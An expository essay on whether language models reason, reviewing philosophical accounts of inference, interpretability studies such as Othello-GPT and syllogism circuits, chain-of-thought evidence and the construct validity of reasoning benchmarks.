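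On one account of inference, the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise it is an association. In the entailment corpus SNLI, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". A person who goes straight from the first sentence to the second may only be associating dogs with animals and fields with the outdoors. Some items in an entailment benchmark may therefore not require an inference even from people.

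The definition doesn't automatically exclude language models. It concerns what a system would do with certain representations, not how the system came to do it, so a rule that a model learned could count as "built into the architecture" even though training doesn't change the model's basic design.

The account may even be too broad. A short program that searches its stored sentences for "if P then Q" and "P", and then adds "Q", nearly meets the definition if its sentences count as thoughts, yet few people would call it much of a reasoner. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could accept this, because they present inference as only one part of conscious reasoning, alongside activities such as searching memory, drawing analogies and weighing probabilities. A model could therefore make real inferences and still be bad at reasoning about anything complicated.

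### Procedures that don't depend on content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a broader contrast between content-specific and content-independent computation. A content-specific step gives suitable results only because of what its input and output are about. Someone who goes directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" relies on a learned link between dogs and barking, which doesn't help them decide what parrots do. A content-independent step works in the same way whatever its inputs are about. The step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would work equally well if the premises were about meerkats.

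A content-independent step needn't be logical or use sentence-like representations. For example, a procedure that measures how similar any two stored memories are is content-independent. Shea uses content-independence to distinguish kinds of computation rather than to define reasoning, but Millière and Buckner use it to suggest what might separate reasoning from association.

The contrast between content-specific and more general steps depends on the level at which we describe a system. Every neural network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way, whatever the numbers stand for. Shea is concerned with a higher level, at which patterns of activity represent things such as edges or words, and treats which kind of step a network takes there as an empirical question. Networks that classify images seem to take content-specific steps, turning one arrangement of edges into one shape and a different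 arrangement into another. In language models, some components seem to do more general jobs, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

Because the Tolo argument uses invented words, a model is unlikely to have learned a link between wugs and being dorvish. With 1,000 made-up names, 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, a tester can write a billion versions of the argument. If a model does well on a random sample of these, it almost certainly isn't relying on a separate learned link for each.

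It may still be doing something very simple. A program that copies whatever comes after "then" gets all billion versions right, and its procedure is content-independent. But if the second sentence is "Tolo is not a wug", the program still wrongly answers that Tolo is dorvish. A test of content-independent inference therefore needs both new words and invalid arguments that look like the valid ones. Content-independence alone is also a low standard, since a pocket calculator meets it.

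Shea thinks people take both kinds of step and can use the same concept in each. This fits the finding that how believable a conclusion is affects how people judge the argument's logic. A model that showed the same effect might have a general procedure that learned associations sometimes interfere with, so mistakes about familiar subjects don't show that the procedure is missing.

### A lower bound for animals without language

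Some animals behave flexibly enough that people have credited them with reasoning. Boghossian discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but it stops for an animal that has proved harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at pellets of birdshot that someone rolls past it. Kornblith says that the plover reasons, because it combines what it perceives with what it has stored about the past. Boghossian disagrees, because the bird doesn't seem to have the kind of control that would let it do otherwise.

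In 2019 Cameron Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference that animals could meet if they behave flexibly but lack language. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a reasoner may use representations that resemble maps or models instead of sentences, and may sort new cases by their similarity to old ones. It may also follow rules of thumb that work well in its surroundings instead of formal logic. A language model would reason in this minimal sense if its internal steps followed general procedures that respond to structure, instead of just activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

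For the Tolo argument, a model might build an internal map of how Tolo, wugs and being dorvish are related, and read the answer off it. The map wouldn't need to be a sentence. The model could do worse when the wording was odd or the conclusion surprising and still count as reasoning, since the standard doesn't require a strict logical rule.

This account fits everyday human thinking better than the stricter ones, but it is vague about how general a procedure must be and how much of an argument's structure it must use. The program that copies the words after "then" works for every made-up word but uses almost none of that structure, so it presumably doesn't count as reasoning. A procedure that handles most conditionals but fails when the "if" part comes second is harder to classify.

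### Reliable success when the system tries

People who evaluate models often care more about what a model can do than how it does it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This is a dispositional view because it concerns what a system would do under certain conditions, whatever goes on inside it.

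The condition about trying matters for cases like the Llama and Mistral models that did much better on entailment once the prompt included a worked example. Without the example, they arguably weren't trying to label the pairs. But "trying" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the result, because otherwise every failure could be counted as not trying, and no failure would count against a capability.

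On a view like this, a model that reliably gave the right answers for new versions of the Tolo argument, valid and invalid, would have the capability to answer such questions. Block's table machine would also have this capability for any questions its table covers.

Harding and Sharadin's proposal is about what it takes to have any capability, and it does not imply that the capability to reason comes down to right answers. A right answer is a success if the capability is answering modus ponens questions correctly. But if the capability is reasoning, a success is an instance of reasoning, and the tester needs some other account to recognise one.

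Reliable success can be harder to achieve than what the stricter accounts require. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind may have modus ponens built in and still follow it in only a small share of cases. Such a mind would sometimes make real inferences, but not reliably.

### The case against model reasoning

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that definitions of reasoning as logical and systematic thinking don't fit how language models work. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a text $x$ and gives a probability $\kappa(y \mid x)$ to each possible continuation $y$. Training makes these probabilities match regularities in the training text. On this view, a model's apparent logic consists of such regularities, and nothing guarantees that it will be consistent.

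Højer also proposes a way to measure how closely a model follows a rule. For a rule such as modus ponens, the model shows "inferential invariance" if

$$\kappa(y \mid x) \geq 1 - \delta$$

for every text $x$ and conclusion $y$ that the rule connects. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the model must give "Tolo is dorvish" a probability of at least 95% after the two premises, and must do as well for every other set of terms. Under a companion measure, the model's output probabilities should hardly change when someone alters the text in a way that preserves its logic.

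The companion measure needs some revision. If a tester replaces "dorvish" with "flimmish" throughout, the logic stays the same but the right conclusion becomes "Tolo is flimmish", so a perfect reasoner would change its answer and fail the test. Inferential invariance is more useful, but it also requires one particular wording. It would count "Therefore, Tolo is dorvish" as a different continuation, even though that answer is just as good.

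The main problem with Højer's argument is that calling a model a Markov kernel doesn't distinguish it from a system that reasons. A program that applied modus ponens flawlessly to any text up to a fixed length would also be a Markov kernel, one that gave the right conclusion a probability of 1. To conclude that the model doesn't reason, Højer has to add that regularities learned from data can't amount to logical inference, which is the point in dispute. Højer also says that good results on the proposed measures would show only that the model's probabilities are stable. If so, no pattern of answers, however consistent, could count as evidence of reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also don't judge reasoning by answers alone, but they describe the kind of internal process that would settle the question.

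Højer makes a better point, which is that many researchers call a model's output "reasoning" because it comes as a series of steps, while the definitions they quote refer to a logical process. Højer is right that the step-by-step format isn't evidence of a logical process.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on abduction, which is inference from an observation to a likely explanation. They argue that models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then pick the battery. On their account, the model is reproducing the way people write about car trouble. It doesn't check its explanation against the world, and it can sound just as confident when the explanation doesn't fit.

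Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems and learned patterns that people don't notice, and they call its occasional superiority "often a sign of overfitting to common patterns". That is a fair explanation for a particular test if someone shows that the training data contained similar problems, or that the score drops when the problems change. Without such evidence, they are assuming what they should prove. They treat failures on altered problems as evidence that models don't reason, but attribute successes to patterns. They also attribute newer models' better explanations to a better statistical approximation of language, so it is hard to see what result would count against their view.

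Floridi and colleagues' point about checking explanations is stronger, and it doesn't beg the question. An explanation can be plausible and false, and a model that works only from text can't inspect the thing being explained. But this applies much more to abduction than to deduction. The conclusion that Tolo is dorvish follows from the premises, so checking it doesn't require observing anything. Even if they are right about abduction, they haven't supported their broader claims that a language model "proves nothing" and doesn't follow rules of logic. Millière and Buckner cite language models that solve advanced competition problems by writing valid proofs step by step.

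### The case for simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite side. They discuss reasoning models, which learn partly from worked solutions, build on their own text in further steps, and sometimes find and correct their mistakes. Kempt and Lavie accept that such a model lacks understanding and common sense, and that its reasoning is brittle. They still count what it does as reasoning, which they define as an ability, possibly "purely behavioral", to solve problems or produce new information through "one's own intellectual capacity".

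The conclusion follows almost at once from that definition, but anyone who thinks reasoning requires a certain kind of process will reject the definition, so the argument can't persuade them. The words "one's own" are also hard to apply. Block's table machine solves problems, but the intellectual capacity arguably belongs to the people who filled in the table. To decide whether a language model's answers come from its own capacity or from the people who wrote its training text, we need to know something about how it produces them, which a purely behavioural definition leaves out.

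Kempt and Lavie's comparison with people is more persuasive. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults often use rules that they can't justify. If learning by imitation disqualified models, it would disqualify much of human reasoning too. But the comparison doesn't show that a model has learned to reason, because one can also imitate the way reasoning is written without doing it.

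Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. A program that simulates an abacus produces real sums, although a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Written reasoning seems closer to the abacus, provided that the steps help produce the answer. If a model writes both premises about Tolo, writes that the second matches the "if" part of the first, and uses this to reach its conclusion, calling the process "simulated" is a weak reason to deny that it is reasoning.

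Sometimes a model's written steps don't produce its answer. Kempt and Lavie mention a study in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the written steps with the same result. They raise this as a problem for people who monitor models, but it is also a problem for their argument that a model reasons because it "thinks out loud". In such cases, the model may still be reasoning internally, but it isn't doing so through the written steps.

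### What evidence each account requires

Højer could agree with Kempt and Lavie about every answer a model gives and still disagree with them about whether it reasons. It therefore helps to state what reasoning requires, and what would meet that requirement, before looking at more evidence.

| Account | Evidence that would satisfy it | Could a benchmark score be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason | Evidence that the system treats the premises as its reason, that this leads it to the conclusion, and that it has enough control for us to hold it responsible | No. Right answers don't show what the system took as its reason. |
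| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: a built-in logical rule acts on sentence-like representations | Evidence from inside the system that it has such representations and that their structure, by way of the rule, causes its answers | No. A system can give the answers that a rule would give without having the rule. |
| Shea's contrast, used as a test of reasoning: the procedure is the same whatever the inputs are about | Evidence that the same internal procedure handles arguments about different subjects, including invented ones | Not alone. High scores on invented terms, with valid and invalid arguments mixed, can make separate learned links very unlikely. |
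| Buckner's lower bound: general procedures respond to structure, but needn't be logical or use sentences | Flexible success in new situations, and evidence that it doesn't come from memorised answers or a trivial trick | Not an ordinary score. Results on many kinds of new problem could make a strong case. |
| Harding and Sharadin: the system would reliably succeed if it tried | Reliable success on a fair sample of the task, under conditions in which the system is trying | Yes, for the capability to do the task. For reasoning, only if reasoning means no more than giving right answers. |

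## Evidence from inside the model

Under several accounts of reasoning, whether a system reasons depends on how it arrives at its answers, which a score doesn't record. Researchers can investigate this directly in a language model, because they can read every number the model computes on its way to an answer, overwrite some of these numbers and let the computation continue.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a fixed series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and artificial neurons then update each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes for a particular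 text are called activations.

### Whether the information is there and whether the model uses it

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to write "are" and not "is". A researcher can test whether the model registers the plural subject by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. If the probe is right about sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

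Even if a probe can read singular or plural from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. The sound of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but nothing in the car responds to the sound. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher changes the part of the activations that encodes singular or plural, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the verb changes too. Millière and Buckner hold that activations represent something only if they carry information about it and the model relies on that information. They also suggest looking at mistakes. When a model wrongly writes "is" after a plural subject, a probe should read "singular", and correcting the activations should correct the verb.

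### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known case uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "C5" or "A4", with no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

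After training, the model's most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of four possible first moves. That version chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen, so it wasn't recalling whole games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25%. The untrained copy serves as a control, because a powerful probe might work out the board from the list of moves by itself. Since the probe couldn't do so from the untrained network's activations, the trained network must have computed much of the board state itself.

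To test whether the model used the board, researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour flipped. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no game in the training data could have contained those boards.

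Li and colleagues had first tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, but these misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model mainly tracks whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a weighted sum that picks out "mine" gives the wrong colour half the time. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%. They could also flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which left only 0.10 errors.

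A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information. The researcher may have looked for it under the wrong description.

### Many local rules

Finding the board state inside Othello-GPT doesn't explain how the model works it out. A person would replay the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. A game can have 60 moves, and the model has eight layers.

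Later work suggests that OthelloGPT combines many small rules instead. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one that Jennifer Lin and colleagues found in a single neuron. The rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as a player's if that player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It is often right, since such a move may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But it doesn't depend on whose discs they were, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the network then have to outweigh it.

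Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a short decision tree that predicts its activity from the state of a few squares. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in their numbering). They then chose two patterns of discs that could each make a given move legal, and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions with the other. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must have been supporting it.

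Millière and Buckner take findings like these as evidence that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single, consistent algorithm. "Heuristics" may make this sound worse than it is, since an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs many local checks. But that program applies one rule to every square, while the network seems to have learned separate rules for separate squares, which puts it nearer the content-specific end of Shea's contrast.

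The model also has more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the model's representation of the board and its predictions of legal moves first become correct. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes become correct at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game, many of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Flipping a disc in the model's representation of the board still changed the predictions correctly in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model was still using the board.

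Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves. It rises over the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, which is hard to explain if the model uses one exact procedure for all positions. They also describe a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues about a version trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one series of moves and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. When a small share of the moves in its games were replaced by other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the board can be read from its internal state almost perfectly, while the model is probably memorising common sequences. "Almost perfectly" overstates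 the accuracy of the championship version that Li and colleagues trained, which chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time and whose board the best probe misread on 9.4% of squares. But the finding is still a good reason to test a model on unusual games before concluding that it understands the board in general.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models apply what they have learned to new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on a few labelled games. If the model organises games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that don't. The models did this only weakly, and tended to group positions with the same legal moves even if the boards differed. Similarly, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately,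 but after further training to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with flipped discs. Othello-GPT can use an internal representation of the board to find legal moves, yet not use it when further trained on a different task, because its original training rewarded only finding legal moves. According to Millière and Buckner, there is also no evidence that it plays out possible futures. Training on random moves did little to encourage this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did find evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a network trained to play well. It represents good future moves internally, and in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

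### Following a chain of variables

Othello-GPT's rules are tied to particular squares. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) give a clearer example of a general procedure in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs that assign values to letters, either directly ("b = 8") or through another letter ("q = b", then "z = q"). The last line names a letter, and the model has to give its value. For z, it has to go from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. Each program has 17 lines and requires one to four such steps. The other lines contain irrelevant chains, some of which branch off from the right one.

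For the first 800 steps of training, the model got about 12% of the programs right, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. At this stage, the model mostly gave the number on the first line or, if there was one, the number on the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9% on programs the model hadn't seen.

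The model had found a shortcut that got more than 90% of programs right when the answer was on the first line. Someone who saw only the 56% might have wrongly concluded that it could follow about half of the chains.

To see how the finished model found its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the relevant chain, for example from 8 to 3, and ran the model on the altered program. They then copied activations from this run into a run on the original program, one place at a time. If the model now answered 3, the copied activations were carrying the number. They found that particular attention heads move the number along the chain in layers 6 to 9, first from the line with the digit to the line that mentions b, then to the next line in the chain. One of these heads helps with both the second and third steps, so the model doesn't have an entirely separate mechanism for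 each.

Swapping the small part of the activations that encodes numbers had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping the part that encodes letters did so 87% of the time. The model thus stores the current letter and number in a form that works for any letter or number. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of content-independent computation, though they leave open whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter conditions for inference. Millière also co-authored the experiment, but the evidence supports calling the computation content-independent.

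The finished model still used the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model usually copied it straight to the end in an early layer, and the general mechanism took over only when this would have given a wrong answer. A model that is right more than 99.9% of the time can therefore still be using a shortcut on many items, and its score doesn't show this.

The account has gaps. In programs with four steps, Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway along the chain, although the model got these programs right. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs. The results don't show whether the mechanism would work for a chain of five steps.

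### A syllogism circuit and what interferes with it

Wu and colleagues' model was trained only on these programs. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on ordinary text. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted an answer as right if the model assigned C a higher probability than B.

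Kim and colleagues found a group of attention heads, or circuit, that produces the answer, C, by correcting a mistake. Early heads raise the probability of B, because the prompt already contains "All A are B" and the model tends to repeat it. Other heads respond to the fact that B occurs in both premises. A head in a middle layer then lowers the probability of B, and later heads pass information about C to the end of the prompt. When they disabled the circuit by replacing its activations with averages, performance fell. When they disabled all the other heads instead, the circuit alone did as well as the whole model. It also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "each A is" in place of "all A are".

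The circuit is general in that it doesn't depend on particular letters, but it is less clear that it follows a rule of logic. Avoiding the term that both premises share gives the right answer here, but it would also turn "All B are A. All B are C" into "Therefore, all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid. They tested the circuit both by disabling it and by keeping only it. It passed both tests for the four forms on which the model was right at least 60% of the time, but for only one of the other 11. Even on "All A are B, all B are C", the model was right just 67% of the time, where picking between B and C at random would give 50%.

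With real words, the circuit was still necessary. When the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the circuit alone could also do most of what the full model did. When a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit alone couldn't match the full model. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that world knowledge stored in other heads interferes with the circuit. That reading isn't obvious, because if the other heads only interfered, the circuit should have done better without them.

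Another of their experiments shows the influence of world knowledge more clearly. The subject of the first premise doesn't affect whether B or C is right. With letters, changing the subject made almost no difference on average to the model's preference for the right answer. With words, the average change was three times as large as the original preference, though it varied a lot between arguments.

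Other small models had similar circuits, but false premises didn't always make them less accurate. Llama 3.2 1B was right 81% of the time with true premises and 70% with false ones, while Pythia 410M, an open research model, was right 40% and 51% of the time. Both were right at least 99% of the time with letters instead of words. So a model can have a procedure that works for any letters and still be less accurate with words, much as people judge arguments less well when the content distracts them.

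### Two-step facts in a commercial model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answers questions without writing any steps. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the model first activated "Texas", then combined it with the idea of naming a capital to reach "Austin", although a model could complete this prompt by association because texts about Dallas often mention Austin. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

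A similar replacement changed the task itself. Given "the opposite of small is", the model normally answers "large". After the researchers replaced the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it answered "little". In both cases, one part of the activations could change while the rest still had its usual effect. We would expect this if the model combines separate pieces of information rather than looking up a stored answer to the whole question.

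The researchers chose these individual prompts because the traces were readable. They said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The traces therefore show that Claude sometimes takes an intermediate step internally, but not how often it does so on a benchmark.

### Written steps as evidence

A reasoning model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, but it may not show how the model got its answer. Anthropic asks whether Claude's written explanation gives the steps it took or is sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". The activations may already determine the answer before the model writes the first step.

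Millière and Buckner observe that when people write out a proof, they rely heavily on each line to get the next. A model reads its earlier text when it writes the next token, so the steps are available to it. This leaves open whether it uses them, as with the board in Othello-GPT.

Testers can check whether a model uses its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 = 102 and 102 + 9 = 111. A tester changes the first result to 112 and lets the model continue from there. If the model now gives 121, it is using the written number. If it still gives 111, it may have ignored the number, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Correcting the error would be a sign of good reasoning, so the tester needs more evidence to interpret an unchanged answer.

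Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in which the validity of a model's chain of thought was surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer was correct. Models trained on invalid or even nonsensical chains of thought could do as well as models trained on valid ones, and sometimes better.

If a model improves after training on worked solutions, that doesn't show that it has learned to solve problems the way the solutions do, because training on invalid solutions can produce the same improvement. This finding is weaker evidence about any particular chain of thought, since a model that doesn't need valid steps may still use them when it has written them.

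There is also a mathematical reason to think that writing steps does something. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in a row before it produces a token, however long the problem is. Each token that it writes goes back in as input and allows another pass through all the layers. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $t$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible series of layers, each using the result of the one before, grows from

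$$L \quad\text{to}\quad L(t+1).$$

For a model with 12 layers that writes 100 tokens, this is an increase from 12 to 1,212.

In Wu and colleagues' model, the number moved along the chain of variables by roughly one assignment per layer. A 12-layer model that works this way can't follow 50 assignments in one pass. But if it writes down each letter it reaches, each pass needs only one lookup. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, on problems like this, whose steps must be done in order. A transformer can solve some of these problems only if it writes intermediate steps. The proof that a single pass isn't enough relies on a standard but unproved assumption, that some problems can't be solved quickly even by working on all their parts at once.

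So if a model reliably solves new problems that need more steps in a row than one pass allows, its written text must be carrying intermediate results, though perhaps not in the way a reader would expect. Some of the text may still be unnecessary, and on an easy problem that fits into one pass, all of it may be. This is consistent with the experiments on invalid traces, because a nonsensical trace also gives a model extra passes, which it may learn to use for something other than what the words mean.

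How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the chain of thought. A valid proof establishes its theorem regardless of what happened in the model's activations, so a mathematician only needs to check the proof. Someone who cites the proof as evidence of how the model works also needs to know that changing a step would have changed what came after it.

### From one task to reasoning in general

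For a narrow task, internal evidence can settle questions that a score can't. Wu and colleagues could tell whether their model solved a program by following the chain or by copying from the first line, although a benchmark would mark both as correct. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's view of validity also requires this kind of evidence, because it holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability causes the scores.

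These experiments worked because the researchers knew what to look for. In Othello, a correct method has to keep track of the discs, or of something equivalent. In the variable programs, it has to get from the letter to the number. A question about why a business failed has no set of intermediate results that every good answer needs. Two good answers might rely on different considerations, and a probe for one set would miss the other, as the probes for black and white missed "mine" and "yours".

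The models that researchers have taken apart most thoroughly are also small. Othello-GPT, which Cao and colleagues studied in November 2026, has only about 25 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is some 40,000 times as large and does thousands of different tasks. Even within the GPT-2 family, Kim and colleagues found that attention heads had more complex roles in larger versions than in smaller ones. Models of similar size can also differ. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the step that lowers the probability of the shared term happens at a different place in the prompt.

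Wu and colleagues' results refute the general claim that a transformer can't learn a content-independent procedure from examples, but they don't show that a commercial language model uses such a procedure when it answers a given exam question. To show that, someone would have to trace how the model answers that question and many others like it. To show that the model has a general ability to reason, rather than a separate mechanism for each kind of problem, they would have to find that it uses the same components for syllogisms, arithmetic and arguments about contracts. Wu and colleagues found this kind of reuse within a single chain, where one attention head was at work in two steps.

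## Evidence from scores on many benchmarks

Psychologists mostly give many people several tests each and study which scores rise and fall together, because they can't overwrite the activity in a person's brain to see how that person solves a syllogism. Researchers can do the same with language models. The method needs only scores, so it works even on commercial models whose internals nobody outside the company can inspect.

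People often treat a score such as 430 right answers out of 500 as a sign of a hidden property of the model, like reasoning. Psychologists call such a property a construct, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* applies the term to AI benchmarks. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct people say it measures.

### Three accounts of construct validity

The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 to decide what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Testers can easily check a typing test by watching people type, but they can't check a reasoning test this way because there is no agreed measure of reasoning to compare it with.

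Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed looking at how a test's scores relate to everything else that should be related to the trait it is meant to measure. On their account, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations. Good reasoners should do well on syllogisms and number sequences, and should tend to have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), but they needn't be especially good at recognising emotions. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit this network.

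Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A company that uses a reasoning benchmark to choose a model for filling in tax forms needs evidence that high-scoring models make fewer mistakes on those forms. The same score might justify that choice without justifying replacing a lawyer with the model. Messick also asked about the ethical consequences of using the score.

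Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) set a stricter standard: a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. If one model outscores another only because it remembers more of the questions, the gap between them doesn't measure reasoning, even if the same gap appears on every other reasoning test. Tracing a model's internal mechanisms is one way to look for such causes.

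### Freiesleben's case for a network

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. His objection to Borsboom's account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving like something that reasons. The internal mechanisms researchers have found are mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to conclude that benchmarks can't measure any ability in a model, because people find words for abilities useful in describing and predicting what models do.

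The objection to Messick and Kane is that they explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but say little about what reasoning is. Kane accepts that claims about abstract constructs usually need the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described.

Freiesleben applies the network account to reasoning in four steps:

1. Researchers set out the network before they write any questions. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (CHC), a widely used theory of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and at the top a general factor, *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others.
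2. They build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items must represent the task and be new to the models. Two independently made benchmarks for the same task should give similar results.
3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, do the same for the other abilities, and compute correlations across many models. Reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores, which would be convergent evidence. They should not correlate with scores for emotional intelligence, which would be discriminant evidence.
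4. If the correlations don't fit, they change the benchmarks or the network. The data alone can't tell them which is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature.

Borsboom objects to this whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause the scores, correlations should follow, so fitting the network is at least necessary. If there is no such cause, a good fit still gives partial support for describing models in terms from human psychology.

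Accepting this reply means conceding most of Borsboom's point, because a model could pass all four steps without having the ability in Borsboom's sense. If models differed in how much of the web they remember, and every reasoning test used material from the web, scores on the tests would correlate because of memory. Even "necessary" is a little too strong, since correlations only describe differences between models. If every model solved syllogisms by the same flawless procedure, they would all score 100%, and those scores would not correlate with scores on any other test.

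Also, the case against the causal account shows only that causal evidence is hard to get. Anyone who thinks, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, that reasoning requires a certain kind of internal process still needs that evidence.

### A worked example with three benchmarks

The usual way to connect scores to hidden abilities is a factor model. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it is

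$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores on several benchmarks, and $f$ is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, called factors. The loadings in the table $L$ show how strongly each factor influences each benchmark. The errors $e$ cover whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as a confusing instruction. If there is only one factor and all the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

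Kearns illustrates convergent and discriminant evidence with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models that do well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with history trivia scores, there is no reason to talk about a mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

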